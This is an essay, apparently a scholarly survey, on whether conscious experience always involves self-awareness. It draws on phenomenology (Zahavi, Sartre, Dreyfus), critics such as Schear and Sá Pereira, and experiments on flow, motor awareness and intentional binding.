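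This is a good argument about what people say and think. It explains why "I am in pain" can be about a particular person even though the speaker does not find out who is in pain: she is one of a range of people whom others can identify, and she could identify them. But the argument is about ascribing a pain, not having one. A baby who cannot ascribe pain to anybody may still feel it, and if Zahavi and Kriegel are right, her pain may be present to her in a way it is to nobody else.

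Evans extended the requirement from pain to every thought about oneself. He held that thoughts have parts that a thinker can recombine. If someone can think "I am hungry" and "Jones is bald", she must be able to understand what it would be for Jones to be hungry and for herself to be bald. Only something with a head can be bald, so the one who is hungry must be the sort of thing that has a head. Evans also pointed to thoughts such as "I was breast-fed" and "I shall die". People understand these thoughts, though they cannot now feel or remember anything that would show they were breast-fed. Such thoughts make sense only if "I" stands for something with a history that other people could know better than the thinker does.

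Evans's other argument starts from perception. A woman who thinks that the rain goes on falling when she is indoors has to explain why she no longer sees it, and the explanation depends on both how things are in the street and where she is. So to have the idea of a world that exists whether or not she perceives it, she must think of herself as located in it. Evans describes this as making sense of ourselves as elements of the objective order. He would agree that an animal might find its way home without any thought of a world that exists unperceived, but he would deny that the animal was thinking about itself.

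P. F. Strawson and Evans both require only a background ability to think of oneself as an object, not an act of doing so. Their arguments therefore do not undermine the existence claim.

### Cassam's stronger requirement

Cassam holds that a self-conscious person must be aware, from the inside, of her thinking, experiencing self "as a physical object among physical objects". He connects this with spatial perception, which he believes includes a sense of oneself as shaped, located and solid.

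Touch best supports his view. When the shop assistant leans on a shelf, she feels that it is solid because it resists her. A shelf can resist only something solid, so in feeling its solidity she seems to feel her own. She feels the pressure in the very body that is leaning, so she does not have to find a body and then work out that it is hers.

This lets Cassam answer a standard objection. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a dispute over whether hunger, pain and the felt position of one's limbs count as awareness of oneself as an object. Those who deny it say that a person might be aware of a body that merely happens to be hers, as Mach was of the man in the mirror. The assistant's case differs from Mach's because the body she is aware of as solid is also what feels the shelf, so Cassam calls it a "subject-object".

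Cassam also holds that a self-conscious creature must be able to think of its different experiences as belonging to the same self. A creature that notices hunger now and cold later does not meet this condition if it has no idea that the same individual felt both. A lasting physical thing is an obvious candidate for that individual.

### Zahavi's replies

In *Embodied subjectivity and objectifying self-consciousness*, Zahavi denies that the dispute is about what selves are made of. A phenomenologist can agree that the assistant is a material being with weight. For Husserl and Sartre, to be an object is to be presented to someone in a certain way, rather than to have a further property like weight or colour. The dispute is about whether the assistant's most basic awareness of herself presents her in that way.

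Zahavi argues that self-consciousness does not always have an object, because a person's body is first of all what she perceives from. When she reaches for a pencil, she may have to look for the pencil but not for her hand. She may inspect her hand as a thing during a medical examination, but this is a later and more specialised attitude. Sartre and Merleau-Ponty add a regress argument. She sees a shelf from one side because of where her body is. If she were aware of her body in the same way, she would need a second body from which to perceive it, and a third from which to perceive the second.

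The regress is convincing against anyone who models bodily awareness on sight. It is less effective against the argument from touch, because the assistant feels her own solidity where she is, not from a point of view. Zahavi would say that feeling the shelf push back is still awareness of the shelf, and that "solid physical object" is how she describes herself afterwards. He considers Cassam's form of self-consciousness sophisticated and theory-laden. Husserl distinguished the everyday attitude, in which people experience themselves as persons among persons, from the "naturalistic" attitude, in which they regard themselves as things subject to causes. Heidegger likewise thought that people are not in the world the way a T-shirt is in a closet.

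These distinctions are sound, but Cassam need not deny them. A waiter who turns sideways to get between two chairs takes account of his width much as he would a trolley's, without adopting a scientific attitude. Phenomenologists also disagree about whether the body is an object. Zahavi cites Bernhard Waldenfels, who observed that Husserl took the body to be both subject and object, while Merleau-Ponty took it to be neither. Husserl's view is fairly close to Cassam's.

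Zahavi's other main argument is that awareness of oneself as a physical object presupposes a self-consciousness without an object, and so cannot be a condition of self-consciousness. This does not quite follow, because two things can presuppose each other, as buying and selling do. Cassam could accept that a person must be aware of herself as the one who feels, and add that she can be aware of this only in feeling herself to be a solid thing among others. To refute him, Zahavi needs a creature that has this simpler awareness without being aware of itself as a physical object.

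Zahavi proposes infants and many mammals as counterexamples, since they cannot introspect. The objection depends on the ubiquity claim if it is about consciousness, and on how much Cassam requires if it is about self-consciousness. If he requires only that a creature feel things resisting its body, a baby pushing against the bars of a cot may qualify, and so would not be a counterexample. But then it is less clear that the baby is aware of herself as *one object among others*, and not just of bars that will not move. If Cassam also requires her to recognise herself as the same subject from one experience to the next, she very probably does not qualify. He must then say that a baby who pulls her hand away from something hot has no awareness of herself as herself. That view is defensible, though many developmental psychologists would reject it.

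## The view that absorbed activity contains no self-consciousness

Sartre wrote that there is no "I" in running for a streetcar. He thought this was because of the way consciousness works, not a lapse of attention, and that the same was true of a reader engrossed in a novel. When he tried to relive a spell of reading, he found the book and its heroes but no "I". He still believed that the reader's consciousness of the heroes was conscious of itself. Some philosophers agree with him about the "I" but deny that absorbed consciousness is conscious of itself. On their view, someone absorbed in an activity is aware only of the world, and self-consciousness begins when something interrupts her.

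### Skilled activity and its disruption

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus defended the most radical version of this view. He wrote about what he called absorbed coping, in which people respond skilfully to a situation without deliberating. *Self-awareness and self-understanding* (Rousse, 2018) gives the everyday example of a guest who adjusts her voice to the atmosphere of a formal dinner. Dreyfus also had chess masters, fighter pilots and Olympic swimmers in mind.

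In a debate that began in 2005, Dreyfus opposed John McDowell, who holds that people's conceptual capacities are at work even when they act without reflecting. Dreyfus answered that a person who is totally absorbed ceases to be a subject. She can step back and think about what she is doing, he argued, but this disrupts her performance, and the "I think" she then attaches to it was not there before. He compared her to a pilot following an airport radio beacon that gives a warning signal only when the plane strays off course. As long as the pilot stays on the beam, Dreyfus wrote, "there is no experience at all".

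Reflection does sometimes disrupt absorbed activity. A pianist who starts to watch her own fingers may well stumble, because attending to her movements, which is a kind of reflection, disturbs her playing. But phenomenologists hold that she was already aware of her playing without attending to it, and such awareness need not compete with the music for her attention. Zahavi (2012), in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first-person authority*, complains that Dreyfus recognises only one kind of self-consciousness, in which a person monitors herself like a spectator. One can therefore accept everything Dreyfus says about disruption and still accept the ubiquity claim.

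Zahavi also asks whether Dreyfus thinks that people experience absorbed coping at all. Dreyfus likened Olympic swimmers at their best to sleepwalkers. If the swimmer really is like a sleepwalker, she has no experience, so her case has no bearing on the ubiquity claim, which is only about conscious experience. If she does experience the race, Dreyfus has to show that she isn't aware of herself in it, and the fact that she isn't monitoring her stroke doesn't show that.

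Rousse finds that Dreyfus wavered on this point. In an earlier debate with John Searle, Dreyfus insisted that "skillful coping is a mode of awareness". Later he allowed that an absorbed footballer is conscious in a minimal sense, because the situation draws her to act. She sees a gap between two opponents as one for her to run through, whereas a spectator who knows the game just as well merely sees that someone could run through it. Similarly, an apple is always edible but looks delicious only to someone who is hungry. Rousse concludes that the footballer is aware of herself in being drawn to act, and that this awareness is inseparable from her awareness of the game. The example makes it very plausible that she is conscious, but it is less clear that she is conscious of herself, since her skill and position could make the gap attract her without her being aware of either.

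Dreyfus thought that reflection distorts unreflective experience, and Zahavi asks how he could know this. Dreyfus would have to compare the experience as reflection presents it with the experience as it was, which would require some access to it other than reflection. He could not rely on what people say in interviews, because he thought they made up their answers afterwards. This is a good objection, but a similar one applies to Zahavi. He accepts that reflection changes experience, though he thinks that at its best it brings out what was already there. He therefore needs a reason to think that the self-awareness people find when they reflect was there before they reflected.

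### The argument from immediate answers

Zahavi argues against this view from how easily people can say what they are doing. Suppose a woman is engrossed in a story, with her attention on neither herself nor her reading. If someone asks what she is doing, she can say at once that she is reading and has been for some time, without observing herself or working anything out. Zahavi infers that the self-consciousness her answer relies on was already present while she read. Sartre drew the same conclusion from his example of a man counting his cigarettes.

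Schear had objected that such answers show only what a person is able to say, and he supports this with a comparison. Suppose someone interrupts the reader to ask whether the world is more than five minutes old, and she says "of course it is" just as promptly. Nobody would conclude that she had been experiencing the age of the world in the background while she read. A prompt answer may show that she already knew something, but not that she was experiencing it.

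The comparison is imperfect because the reader's belief about the age of the world never changes, whereas her knowledge of what she is doing changes with her activity. An hour ago she would have said that she was cooking. Zahavi could argue that only continuous awareness of her activities would keep this knowledge up to date. But a shopper who has turned several corners in a large store can often point to the entrance without hesitation. Her sense of its direction has changed with every turn, yet she need not have experienced that direction at each step. People can evidently keep track of something without being continuously conscious of it.

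Schear also explains why the argument is tempting. The reader already knew, in the ordinary sense of the word, that she was reading, and it is easy to slide from this truism to the claim that she was experiencing herself as reading. The argument therefore supports no more than what philosophers of action had already made plausible about the shop assistant, that she knew she was counting.

Schear's best-known objection is an analogy with a refrigerator light. Someone unfamiliar with refrigerators might think the light is always on, because it is on whenever he opens the door. According to Schear, a philosopher makes the same mistake if she concludes that people are always self-conscious because they are self-conscious whenever someone asks what they are doing. The risk is greatest when she examines her own experience, because she is already highly self-conscious when she does so.

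Zahavi replied that the objection "remains stuck in the subject–object model". This does not seem to answer it, because Schear need not assume that self-awareness has an object, only that it might begin when the question is asked. A better reply would use Frankfurt's image of consciousness as a self-revealing light. If consciousness is like this, then when the story appears to the reader, her consciousness of it must also be apparent to her, whether or not anyone is checking. But this assumes that nothing can appear to a person unless she is aware of its appearing, which is what Schear doubts.

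The refrigerator analogy gives us a reason not to infer that self-consciousness is always present just because we find it whenever we check, but it does not show that absorbed activity lacks self-consciousness. With a real refrigerator, we could leave a camera inside to see whether the light is off when the door is shut. We have no equivalent check for unreflective moments, because we learn about them by asking people or remembering our own, and both involve reflection.

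Schear's rival explanation relies on the capacity for first-person thought, which he also appeals to against the regress. The question prompts the reader to use this capacity. Before that, her experience belonged to someone who could have claimed it at any time, so it was not anonymous, but she was not actually conscious of it as hers. Schear thinks Zahavi mistakes always having this capacity for always using it.

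Responding to Schear and other critics, Zahavi considers a woman admiring a portrait. Either she is aware only of the portrait, or she is also aware of her admiring, in a way that nobody else is. He rejects the first option because seeing a green square is different from imagining or remembering one, even if the square is the same. His opponents can accept this but reply that the difference may lie in how the square appears, not in an awareness of seeing or imagining. A square that someone sees seems to be there in front of her, unlike one that she imagines.

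Schear adapts an example from Sartre. A woman has been reading all evening and is getting tired. The words begin to quiver, and some of them appear as words she will have to read again. She is still wrapped up in the story, but she is now also apparent to herself as the one reading it. Schear compares the difference between a fully absorbed reader and this woman to the difference between dancing with a familiar partner and dancing at a school dance. Zahavi might say that the absorbed reader has the same self-awareness and notices it less. If Schear is right, however, self-consciousness comes and goes during unreflective reading, and the ubiquity claim is false. His example would still support the existence claim. The tired reader seems to be aware of herself while her thoughts are still on the heroes of the novel, which makes her awareness a good candidate for the kind of self-consciousness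 that phenomenologists describe.

### Unconscious registration and later self-attribution

Sá Pereira (2026), in *For-me-ness: a critical assessment of the phenomenal mineness thesis*, gives a rival explanation based on psychological mechanisms. A woman drives home along a familiar road and says afterwards that she was on autopilot. While she drove, her brain registered where the kerb and the other cars were in relation to her eyes, head and body. Sá Pereira calls this unconscious process egocentric registration, and uses it to explain both how she steered and why the road looked the way it does from the driver's seat. He thinks she was conscious of the road but had no sense that the experience was hers.

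In his view, that sense of ownership arises when the information enters a lasting model of herself, which she uses to remember, plan and report. This doesn't always happen. He predicts that people will have a stronger sense of owning their experiences when they are assessing themselves or when something upsets them, and a weaker one when they are absorbed. On this view, when she says "I drove home on autopilot", she is attributing the drive to herself afterwards, from traces it left in memory.

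Sá Pereira argues against the claim that a felt "mineness" belongs to every experience before anyone attributes the experience to herself. He does not deny that every experience is somebody's, or that people experience the world from a point of view, and he allows that skilled action may include some background awareness of oneself. But since nearly everyone accepts that brains register positions unconsciously and that people can attribute experiences to themselves, he argues that defenders of mineness must say what this further feature explains. This is a strong objection to the argument from immediate answers, which relies on mineness as an explanation.

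Sá Pereira considers the objection that such mechanisms explain how an experience comes about, not how things appear to the person who has it. He answers that for something to appear to her just is for her to represent the world accurately within a system organised around her body. But when someone with blindsight faces a lemon, no lemon appears to her, even though her brain must represent something about it. Conscious experience must therefore involve something more, which Sá Pereira does not identify, but it does not follow that this is self-awareness.

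### Whether any report could count against for-me-ness

Sá Pereira's second objection is that for-me-ness is compatible with whatever people say. Musicians and climbers describe deep absorption in words like "it was as if I wasn't there anymore", and defenders of for-me-ness reply that such people still had a tacit awareness of themselves. He asks only for some possible observation that would weaken the claim, not for a decisive test, and he can find none. He admits that he cannot use these reports to refute for-me-ness either, because they fit both its presence and its absence.

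The charge is fair against anyone who offers absorbed experience as evidence for for-me-ness, because if no description of absorption could count against the claim, none can count in its favour. The charge does less damage to the claim itself, since some truths about experience can't be refuted by people's reports. Zahavi and Kriegel compare for-me-ness to the fact that all experiences last for some time. If a meditator says that time stopped, we don't conclude that her experience had no duration.

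However, we can overrule the meditator because a clock shows that ten minutes went by, and we have no such independent measure of for-me-ness. Its defenders therefore need an argument that an experience could not lack it. They have such arguments, including the regress, and others can criticise these as they would any argument. But the defenders cannot also present the claim as something that anyone will find by describing experience carefully.

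Sá Pereira can similarly account for reports that seem to conflict with his theory. If a climber insists that she was aware of herself throughout the climb, he can answer that she attributed the experience to herself afterwards. He would be better placed than his opponents if scientists could establish, without relying on people's reports, when an experience enters someone's model of herself. He cites brain imaging as indirect evidence against Zahavi.

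### What brain activity shows about absorption

Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach of the Weizmann Institute in Israel published the best-known experiment in 2006. Scientific American reports that they scanned nine people with functional magnetic resonance imaging. *Lose Yourself*, a neuroscience blog post (Neurocritic, 2006), describes the tasks. The volunteers looked at pictures or listened to short musical clips. In one condition, a new item came every three seconds, and they said whether a picture showed an animal or a clip included a trumpet. In a more demanding version, the items came every second. In the introspective condition, the volunteers were given the same items at the slower rate and rated their emotional reaction to each as high or low.

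Parts of the frontal cortex, especially the superior frontal gyrus, were more active when people rated their feelings than when they sorted the items at the same speed. During the sorting tasks, activity there fell below its resting level. In the Weizmann Institute's *Lost in Thought* (2006), Malach finds it tempting to turn from the Western idea that there is "someone always minding the store" towards Eastern ideas that a person must abandon the self to engage fully with the world.

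The experiment counts against theories on which conscious perception needs an inner observer who depends on the same cortex as introspection. But volunteers who rate their own feelings are reflecting, so the comparison shows that people perceive consciously while the activity associated with reflection declines. Sartre and Zahavi would expect this, since they did not think pre-reflective self-consciousness was a faint kind of reflection. Neurocritic finds the result unsurprising because nobody can do both tasks well at once. The resting level is also a doubtful baseline, since on a common view people lying idle in a scanner spend much of the time thinking about themselves.

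Christoff, Cosmelli and colleagues (2011), in *Specifying the self for cognitive neuroscience*, argue that experiments of this kind study only half of self-experience. They borrow William James's distinction between the "Me", the self as something one knows about, and the "I", the self that knows and acts. When someone bites into a lemon, her nervous system relates the command to bite to the sour taste that follows, and so distinguishes changes she causes from changes that come from elsewhere. In their view, this specifies her as the agent without representing her as an object. They expect demanding tasks to suppress the "Me" and strengthen the experience of being an "I". They point out that some of the regions that become more active in such tasks, including the supplementary motor cortex, relate movement to sensation in this way. They also note that introspection draws on regions outside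 the network whose activity drops.

This proposal makes it unsafe to infer from reduced activity in a few frontal areas that people lose all self-awareness, but it does not show that they keep any. A nervous system can distinguish its own effects from outside ones without anyone being aware of the distinction, and Sá Pereira cites much the same mechanism as an example of unconscious registration. Christoff and colleagues themselves leave open whether every conscious process specifies a self, even minimally.

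### Flow

Studies of flow come closer to the experiences Dreyfus had in mind. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi introduced the term in the 1970s for complete immersion in an activity whose difficulty matches one's skill. *Enhanced functional connectivity between the default mode network and executive control network* (Barnett and Vasiu, 2026) reviews the brain research. In one study, 27 people did arithmetic that was too easy, too hard, or adjusted to their ability. When the difficulty suited them, blood flow fell in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area neuroscientists associate with thinking about oneself. In another, researchers recorded the electrical brain activity of 32 jazz guitarists as they improvised, and the guitarists rated how much flow they felt. Frontal activity was lower in the high-flow performances.

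Other findings fit less well. People who played Tetris and Pong at a suitable level of difficulty reported the most flow and showed more activity in frontal and parietal areas that support attention. Barnett and Vasiu call the overall findings inconsistent, and mention small samples and the difficulty of producing flow reliably in a laboratory.

Even a consistent pattern would leave the philosophical question open. People doing sums that are too easy have time to think about their own concerns, and people doing sums that are too hard may worry about failing. Someone doing sums of the right difficulty would naturally do less of both. She would then lose self-consciousness in the everyday sense, in which a nervous speaker has too much of it. Psychologists also include this loss in the concept of flow. *Spatiotemporal dynamics of flow experience*, which describes an experiment with 43 people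 playing a video game, characterises flow partly by "a diminished sense of self". Participants' agreement that they felt less of a self in flow is therefore weak evidence about absorption in general.

*Forgetting ourselves in flow* (Parvizi-Wayne, Sandved-Smith and colleagues) describes a puzzle about people in flow, who report losing self-awareness but seem to be in control of their performance. An improvising guitarist who plays an unintended note may build the next phrase around it. She is evidently keeping track of what she plays, but she may not be aware of herself, because she might follow every note closely and give no thought to who is playing. An expert's attention to her performance and her awareness of herself are separate, so Dreyfus could be wrong about attention and right about self-consciousness, or the reverse.

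Some of the reports that Sá Pereira groups with flow describe mind-wandering, not absorption. He cites people whose eyes moved along the lines of a book while, as they put it, they weren't really there. Their minds were elsewhere, perhaps on a quarrel or a holiday, so they may have been thinking about themselves the whole time.

### Reports of experience without a self

More extreme reports come from accidents, drugs and meditation. Coseru (2024), in *Can There Be Something It Is Like to Be No One*, quotes the psychiatrist Philip Sullivan, who injured his head in a car accident. Sullivan remembered a kind of awareness with "no I as its subject and no content as its object". A man in a study of psychedelic drugs said that a bright yellow-white light consumed him, and that nobody was inside or outside it.

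Such reports may not all describe the same loss. Millière, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018), in *Psychedelics, Meditation, and Self-Consciousness*, distinguish the sense of self that depends on memories, plans and thoughts about one's life from the sense of being a body with a boundary. They suggest that drugs and meditation affect the two differently. A preregistered 2024 study, which Bownds (2026) singles out for its method, found weaker beta oscillations, a rhythm of electrical activity, in the posterior medial cortex during meditation that suspends the bodily sense of self. A meditator who no longer feels where her body ends may still be aware of her experience in the way Zahavi describes.

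Coseru thinks that experience never completely loses its subjective character. Meditators often belong to traditions that teach that the division between self and world is an illusion, so it is hard to tell whether they are describing an experience or interpreting it. This caution is reasonable, but it does not apply to Sullivan, who was not trying to overcome that division when his car crashed. Coseru also argues more generally that every experience must have a subject, because nobody could undergo an experience, let alone report it, unless it was given to someone.

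If this is a necessary truth, no testimony could count against it, which is Sá Pereira's complaint. The appeal to reporting also resembles the argument from immediate answers. Sullivan can now say that the episode happened to him, but that does not show that he was aware of himself at the time. His testimony is also not strong evidence that he wasn't, because failing to remember an "I" is different from remembering that there was none, and a man recovering from a head injury is not well placed to tell the two apart.

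If Sullivan's description is nonetheless accurate, then at least one conscious experience included no self-consciousness, and the ubiquity claim is false. The same would follow if Dreyfus were right that a footballer can be conscious of the game without being conscious of herself in any way. Neither case affects the existence claim, because a patient who tells the dentist that she is in pain may still be aware of herself without making herself an object.

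## Do people know what they are doing by observing themselves?

A woman is walking down the aisle of a bus when the driver brakes, and the jolt throws her two steps further. She feels her legs move the whole time, and they feel like hers, but only the first steps feel like something she is doing. In the usual terms, she has a sense of ownership throughout but a sense of agency only while she walks. In *Minimal self-consciousness and the flying man argument*, Gallagher (2023) treats both as features of pre-reflective self-awareness. He considers ownership more basic, since a person who is doing nothing has no sense of agency.

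Anscombe would say that a woman who is walking knows she is walking because she intends to, without observing herself. Many psychologists explain her sense of agency as the result of comparing how a movement should feel with how it does feel. If they are right, she may know from evidence that she is walking, even if she never looks at her legs.

### Predicted and actual feedback

Psychologists call this explanation the comparator model. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* summarises a version that Sarah-Jayne Blakemore and her colleagues proposed. When a man reaches for a cup, it works roughly like this:

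1. His motor system sends a command to the muscles of his arm.
2. It also uses a copy of the command, the efference copy, to predict what the movement will feel and look like.
3. As the arm moves, his eyes, skin, muscles and joints supply the actual feedback.
4. A comparator registers the mismatch between the two. If the mismatch is small, the motor system corrects the reach, which still feels like his own doing. If it is large, he may notice that something is wrong.

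Suppose the motor command should move his hand 20 centimetres in the first half-second. If feedback indicates that it has moved 18, the mismatch is 2 centimetres, and the motor system lengthens the reach without his noticing. If a passer-by knocks his elbow and the hand moves 29 centimetres, the mismatch is 9, and he feels the knock. Suppose instead that he is sitting still and someone pulls his hand forward 20 centimetres. He has issued no command, so the predicted movement is zero and the mismatch is 20. His hand moves as far as in a normal reach, but the movement feels like something that happened to him.

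The model also explains why it is hard to tickle oneself. Georgie, Schillaci and Hafner (2019), in *An interdisciplinary overview of developmental indices and behavioral measures*, describe an experiment by Blakemore's team in which people moved a robot arm with their left hand while a second robot stroked their right hand. These strokes felt less intense than strokes the people had not produced. The strokes felt more ticklish when the team delayed them or changed their direction, so that they no longer matched the movement of the left hand.

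Feedback is not the only source of awareness of movement. *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that when Simon Gandevia and colleagues anaesthetised people's arms to block feedback from them, the people could still sense where the arm was, using information from their motor commands. *Modulation of Motor Awareness* describes a study in which Haggard and Magno used a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex to delay people's hand movements. The delay barely changed when people thought they had moved.

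So the comparator model does not turn self-knowledge into self-observation. The comparison takes place in the man's nervous system, and he does not observe anything merely because it occurs. No step establishes whose command it was, because his comparator receives copies only of his own commands, much as Ismael's Tucson directory lists only Tucson numbers. If his sense of agency depends on the comparator, this would help explain why he need not ask who is reaching for the cup. But his awareness could still depend on feedback, and could be wrong when the feedback is wrong.

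### Correcting a movement without knowing it

People often correct a movement before they know that it needs correcting. Castiello, Paulignan and Jeannerod (1991), in *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness*, asked people to reach for an object that sometimes jumped just as the hand set off. They had to adjust their reach and call out "Tah!" as soon as they noticed the jump. The hand reached peak acceleration after 107 milliseconds when the object jumped and after 120 when it stayed put. The call came 420 milliseconds after the jump, more than 300 milliseconds after the hand began to adjust. Doing both tasks at once did not cause the delay. People adjusted just as fast when they said nothing, and called out just as late when they were not reaching.

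Part of the delay in calling out is the time it takes to speak, so people must have noticed the jump somewhat earlier. The experiment shows that people can start correcting a movement before they are aware of the reason for the correction. But the call marks when they noticed that the object had moved, so the experiment does not show how much they knew about their hands.

Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998), in *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor-Performance in Normal Subjects*, tested how well people know their own hand movements. People drew lines straight ahead on a tablet, while a mirror hid the hand and showed them only the line on a computer screen. On some trials the computer tilted the line to one side by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. People consistently steered the hand to the other side to keep the visible line straight. But when asked which way the hand had gone, they grossly underestimated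 how far it had strayed. Nine people misperceived even the direction, and only four got it right. People also did poorly when they showed the direction by drawing a line with their eyes closed.

Fourneret and Jeannerod's conclusion that people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate seems too strong. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021), Pereira, Skiba and colleagues had 31 people steer a cursor to a target with a joystick, and on 79 per cent of trials they rotated its path by about 20 degrees on average. People brought the cursor to the target whether or not they noticed the rotation, and they noticed it 67 per cent of the time. Going only by how far the cursor strayed on the screen, they would have noticed it about 42 per cent of the time, so they must have had some other information, perhaps from the hand itself. When they reported no rotation,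 they were less confident the further the cursor had strayed. They evidently had some sense that the movement had gone less smoothly, though not enough to say what had happened.

People also accept distorted movements as their own. In the most recent of these experiments, Fasola, Betka and colleagues (2026), in *Motor equivalence in motor awareness*, had people move a cursor with a joystick or by leaning with the whole body, and rotated its path by up to 30 degrees. People accepted the movement as theirs half the time when the rotation was about 27 degrees for the hand and 22 for the body. Those who tolerated larger rotations with one usually did so with the other. People also rejected about one in ten of their own movements when the path was unaltered. Thresholds vary with the task. In *Cognitive Loading Affects Motor Awareness and Movement Kinematics but Not Locomotor Trajectories*, a study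 of walking in virtual reality, the threshold was 14.7 degrees.

A person's sense of agency is thus less sensitive than her motor system, which compensates for rotations that she accepts as part of her own movement. A comparator theory of the sense of agency must therefore include a further factor that determines which mismatches reach awareness. The results also fit Sá Pereira's view, since people steer by information that they never consciously attribute to themselves. But the results do not show that these people were unaware of drawing.

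### Taking someone else's hand for one's own

In the early 1960s the psychologist Torsten Nielsen used a mirror to make people think they were watching their own hand draw, when they were actually seeing another person's hand in the same place. When that hand moved differently from theirs, people still took it to be their own. Some felt that a force was pulling it, or compared the experience to driving on ice. *The alien-hand experiment* (2005) revived the procedure with 26 people and analysed what they said about it. Nielsen's participants doubted their control over the hand but still felt it was theirs, so their sense of ownership outlasted their sense of agency, as it did for the woman on the bus.

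Daprati, Franck and colleagues (1997), in *Looking for the agent*, asked 30 healthy people and 30 people with schizophrenia to make simple finger and wrist movements without seeing their hand directly. A television screen showed, in real time, either their own hand or an experimenter's, and participants had to say whether it was theirs. When the experimenter's hand made the same movement, healthy participants mistook it for their own about 30 per cent of the time. Patients with hallucinations or delusions did so more often. In a later version, people saw both hands at once. When nothing distinguished the two, they could only guess, and they mistook the other person's hand for their own more often than the reverse.

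These mistakes need not trouble the followers of Wittgenstein and Shoemaker, even though people were right that a hand was moving and wrong about whose it was. The participants were judging by sight, as the sister on the sofa was when she looked down at the crossed legs. They could work out whether the hand on the screen was theirs only by comparing its movements with movements they already knew they were making. Nobody in the experiment wondered who was moving her own finger. Shoemaker's regress argument would lead one to expect this.

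The experiment concerns only the judgements people make when asked about a hand, so it does not show whether Zahavi or Cassam is right.

### The interval that seems too short

Schear's refrigerator analogy illustrated the problem that we learn about unreflective experience by asking people to reflect on it. In 2002 Patrick Haggard and his colleagues found an effect that seemed to avoid this problem. Participants pressed a key, which produced a tone shortly afterwards, and used a clock with a rotating hand to say when each had happened. According to Georgie and colleagues, participants placed the key press later than it really was and the tone earlier, so the two seemed closer together. This did not happen when a magnetic pulse to the brain made them move involuntarily. Haggard called the effect intentional binding.

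Other researchers ask people to estimate the interval. Suppose someone judges a 250-millisecond gap to be 190 milliseconds when she presses the key herself and 230 when an experimenter pushes her finger down. Binding is the 40-millisecond difference between the two estimates, not the 60 milliseconds by which she underestimated the gap when she pressed the key herself, because people misjudge short intervals anyway.

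Many psychologists have used the size of this difference to measure the sense of agency, and *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) still does. It treats binding as a measure of a "pre-reflective" feeling of agency, which it contrasts with the judgement of agency that people give on a rating scale. If binding did measure such a feeling, it would be something like the camera inside Schear's refrigerator, since researchers could detect the feeling without asking people whether they feel in control.

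The evidence is increasingly against the view that people know what they are doing by observing themselves. NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) describes a virtual reality experiment by Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues. Volunteers either pressed a button or kept still while they saw a virtual hand press it and felt the touch on their own hand. They showed as much binding when they had not intended or done anything as when they pressed the button themselves.

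In *No evidence in favor of the existence of "intentional" binding*, Kong, Aberkane and colleagues (2024) compared trials in which people pressed a button to light a virtual bulb, an experimenter pressed their finger onto the button, or the bulb appeared and then lit up without any movement. Binding was about as strong for the passive press as for the voluntary one, and both differed from the trials without movement. In *The sense of agency in near and far space*, Kong, Vernet and Farnè (2026) reanalysed the data separately for a near and a distant bulb. For the near bulb, the data were about nine times as likely if voluntary movement added nothing to binding as if it strengthened it. Kong and colleagues attribute binding to the integration of sensory signals and the ability to predict when things will happen. Cao finds in *A spatial-attentional mechanism underlies action-related distortions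 of time judgment* that attention also affects binding.

*My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting* (2026) reports another failure to replicate. Its 34 participants showed no intentional binding at delays of 200, 400 or 600 milliseconds, and at the two longer delays the gap seemed shorter after a passive movement than after an active one. The paper infers that they had no implicit sense of agency. It seems at least as likely that the measure failed, since they had moved voluntarily and the binding effect is known to be fragile. For example, *Common intentional binding effects across diverse sensory modalities in touch-free voluntary actions* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found the effect at 250 milliseconds but not at 550 or 850.

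Some recent findings do link binding to people's reports of agency. *Mirror-gazing-induced dissociation impairs self-reported and implicit sense of agency* found that people who had gazed into a mirror until they felt detached from themselves had a weaker sense of agency on both self-reported and implicit measures. In *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency*, a preregistered study from 2026, binding was related to reported agency when two people acted together, but not when a person acted with a computer. But *Intentional binding decreases during learning* found that binding weakened as people learned a task, although people generally report more agency as they perform better. So at most, binding varies with the sense of agency in some situations, for reasons that may have nothing to do with intention.

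Even a reliable link would not be enough to support the phenomenologists' view. Kong and colleagues point out that an implicit measure of agency is not the same as a measure of implicit agency. Blushing, for example, is an implicit measure of embarrassment because nobody has to ask the person how they feel, but the person may still be explicitly aware of being embarrassed. To use binding as evidence of pre-reflective awareness, researchers would have to show that it increases with intention in people who are not reflecting on their control, while everything those people see, feel and can predict stays the same, and nobody has yet shown this.

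### The cricket's song

A male cricket sings by rubbing its forewings together, and the song is loud enough to dull its own hearing. To learn how the cricket avoids this, James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig recorded from its auditory neurons and found that something inhibits them during each chirp but not in the pauses, when the cricket can hear other sounds. The inhibition continued in crickets that sang silently after the researchers removed a wing, so it must come from the motor system and not from the sound. In 2006 Poulet and Hedwig traced it to a single neuron, which fires in time with the chirps and inhibits the auditory neurons.

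The neuron's signal is specific to the cricket itself, because it accompanies the cricket's own song and not a rival's. But it works simply by reducing the response to sound at the right moments. It neither represents the cricket as the singer nor requires the cricket to be conscious.

This is a problem for Christoff and colleagues, since the cricket's nervous system also relates motor commands to their sensory effects. Either the cricket has a minimal experience of itself, or the human process needs something more to count as self-experience. The same goes for newborn babies. Georgie and colleagues report that newborns turn towards a touch on the cheek almost three times as often when it comes from someone else as when they touch themselves. Babies may well be aware of themselves, but this difference in behaviour is weak evidence that they are.

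Perhaps the missing ingredient is consciousness, and the signal becomes self-consciousness when it contributes to what an action feels like. Woźniak (2018), in *"I" and "Me"*, denies that this would give us a self that is not an object. He accepts that people normally feel only their own limbs from the inside, but argues that such feelings are still things they experience. Because the feelings are always one's own, they are central to one's picture of oneself, but they are not the subject who has the experience. His argument is convincing against attempts to build a subject out of bodily sensations. But he uses "object" in the thin sense, which covers everything in consciousness, so phenomenologists can agree with much of what he says and still deny that the woman on the bus feels her walking as something distinct from herself.

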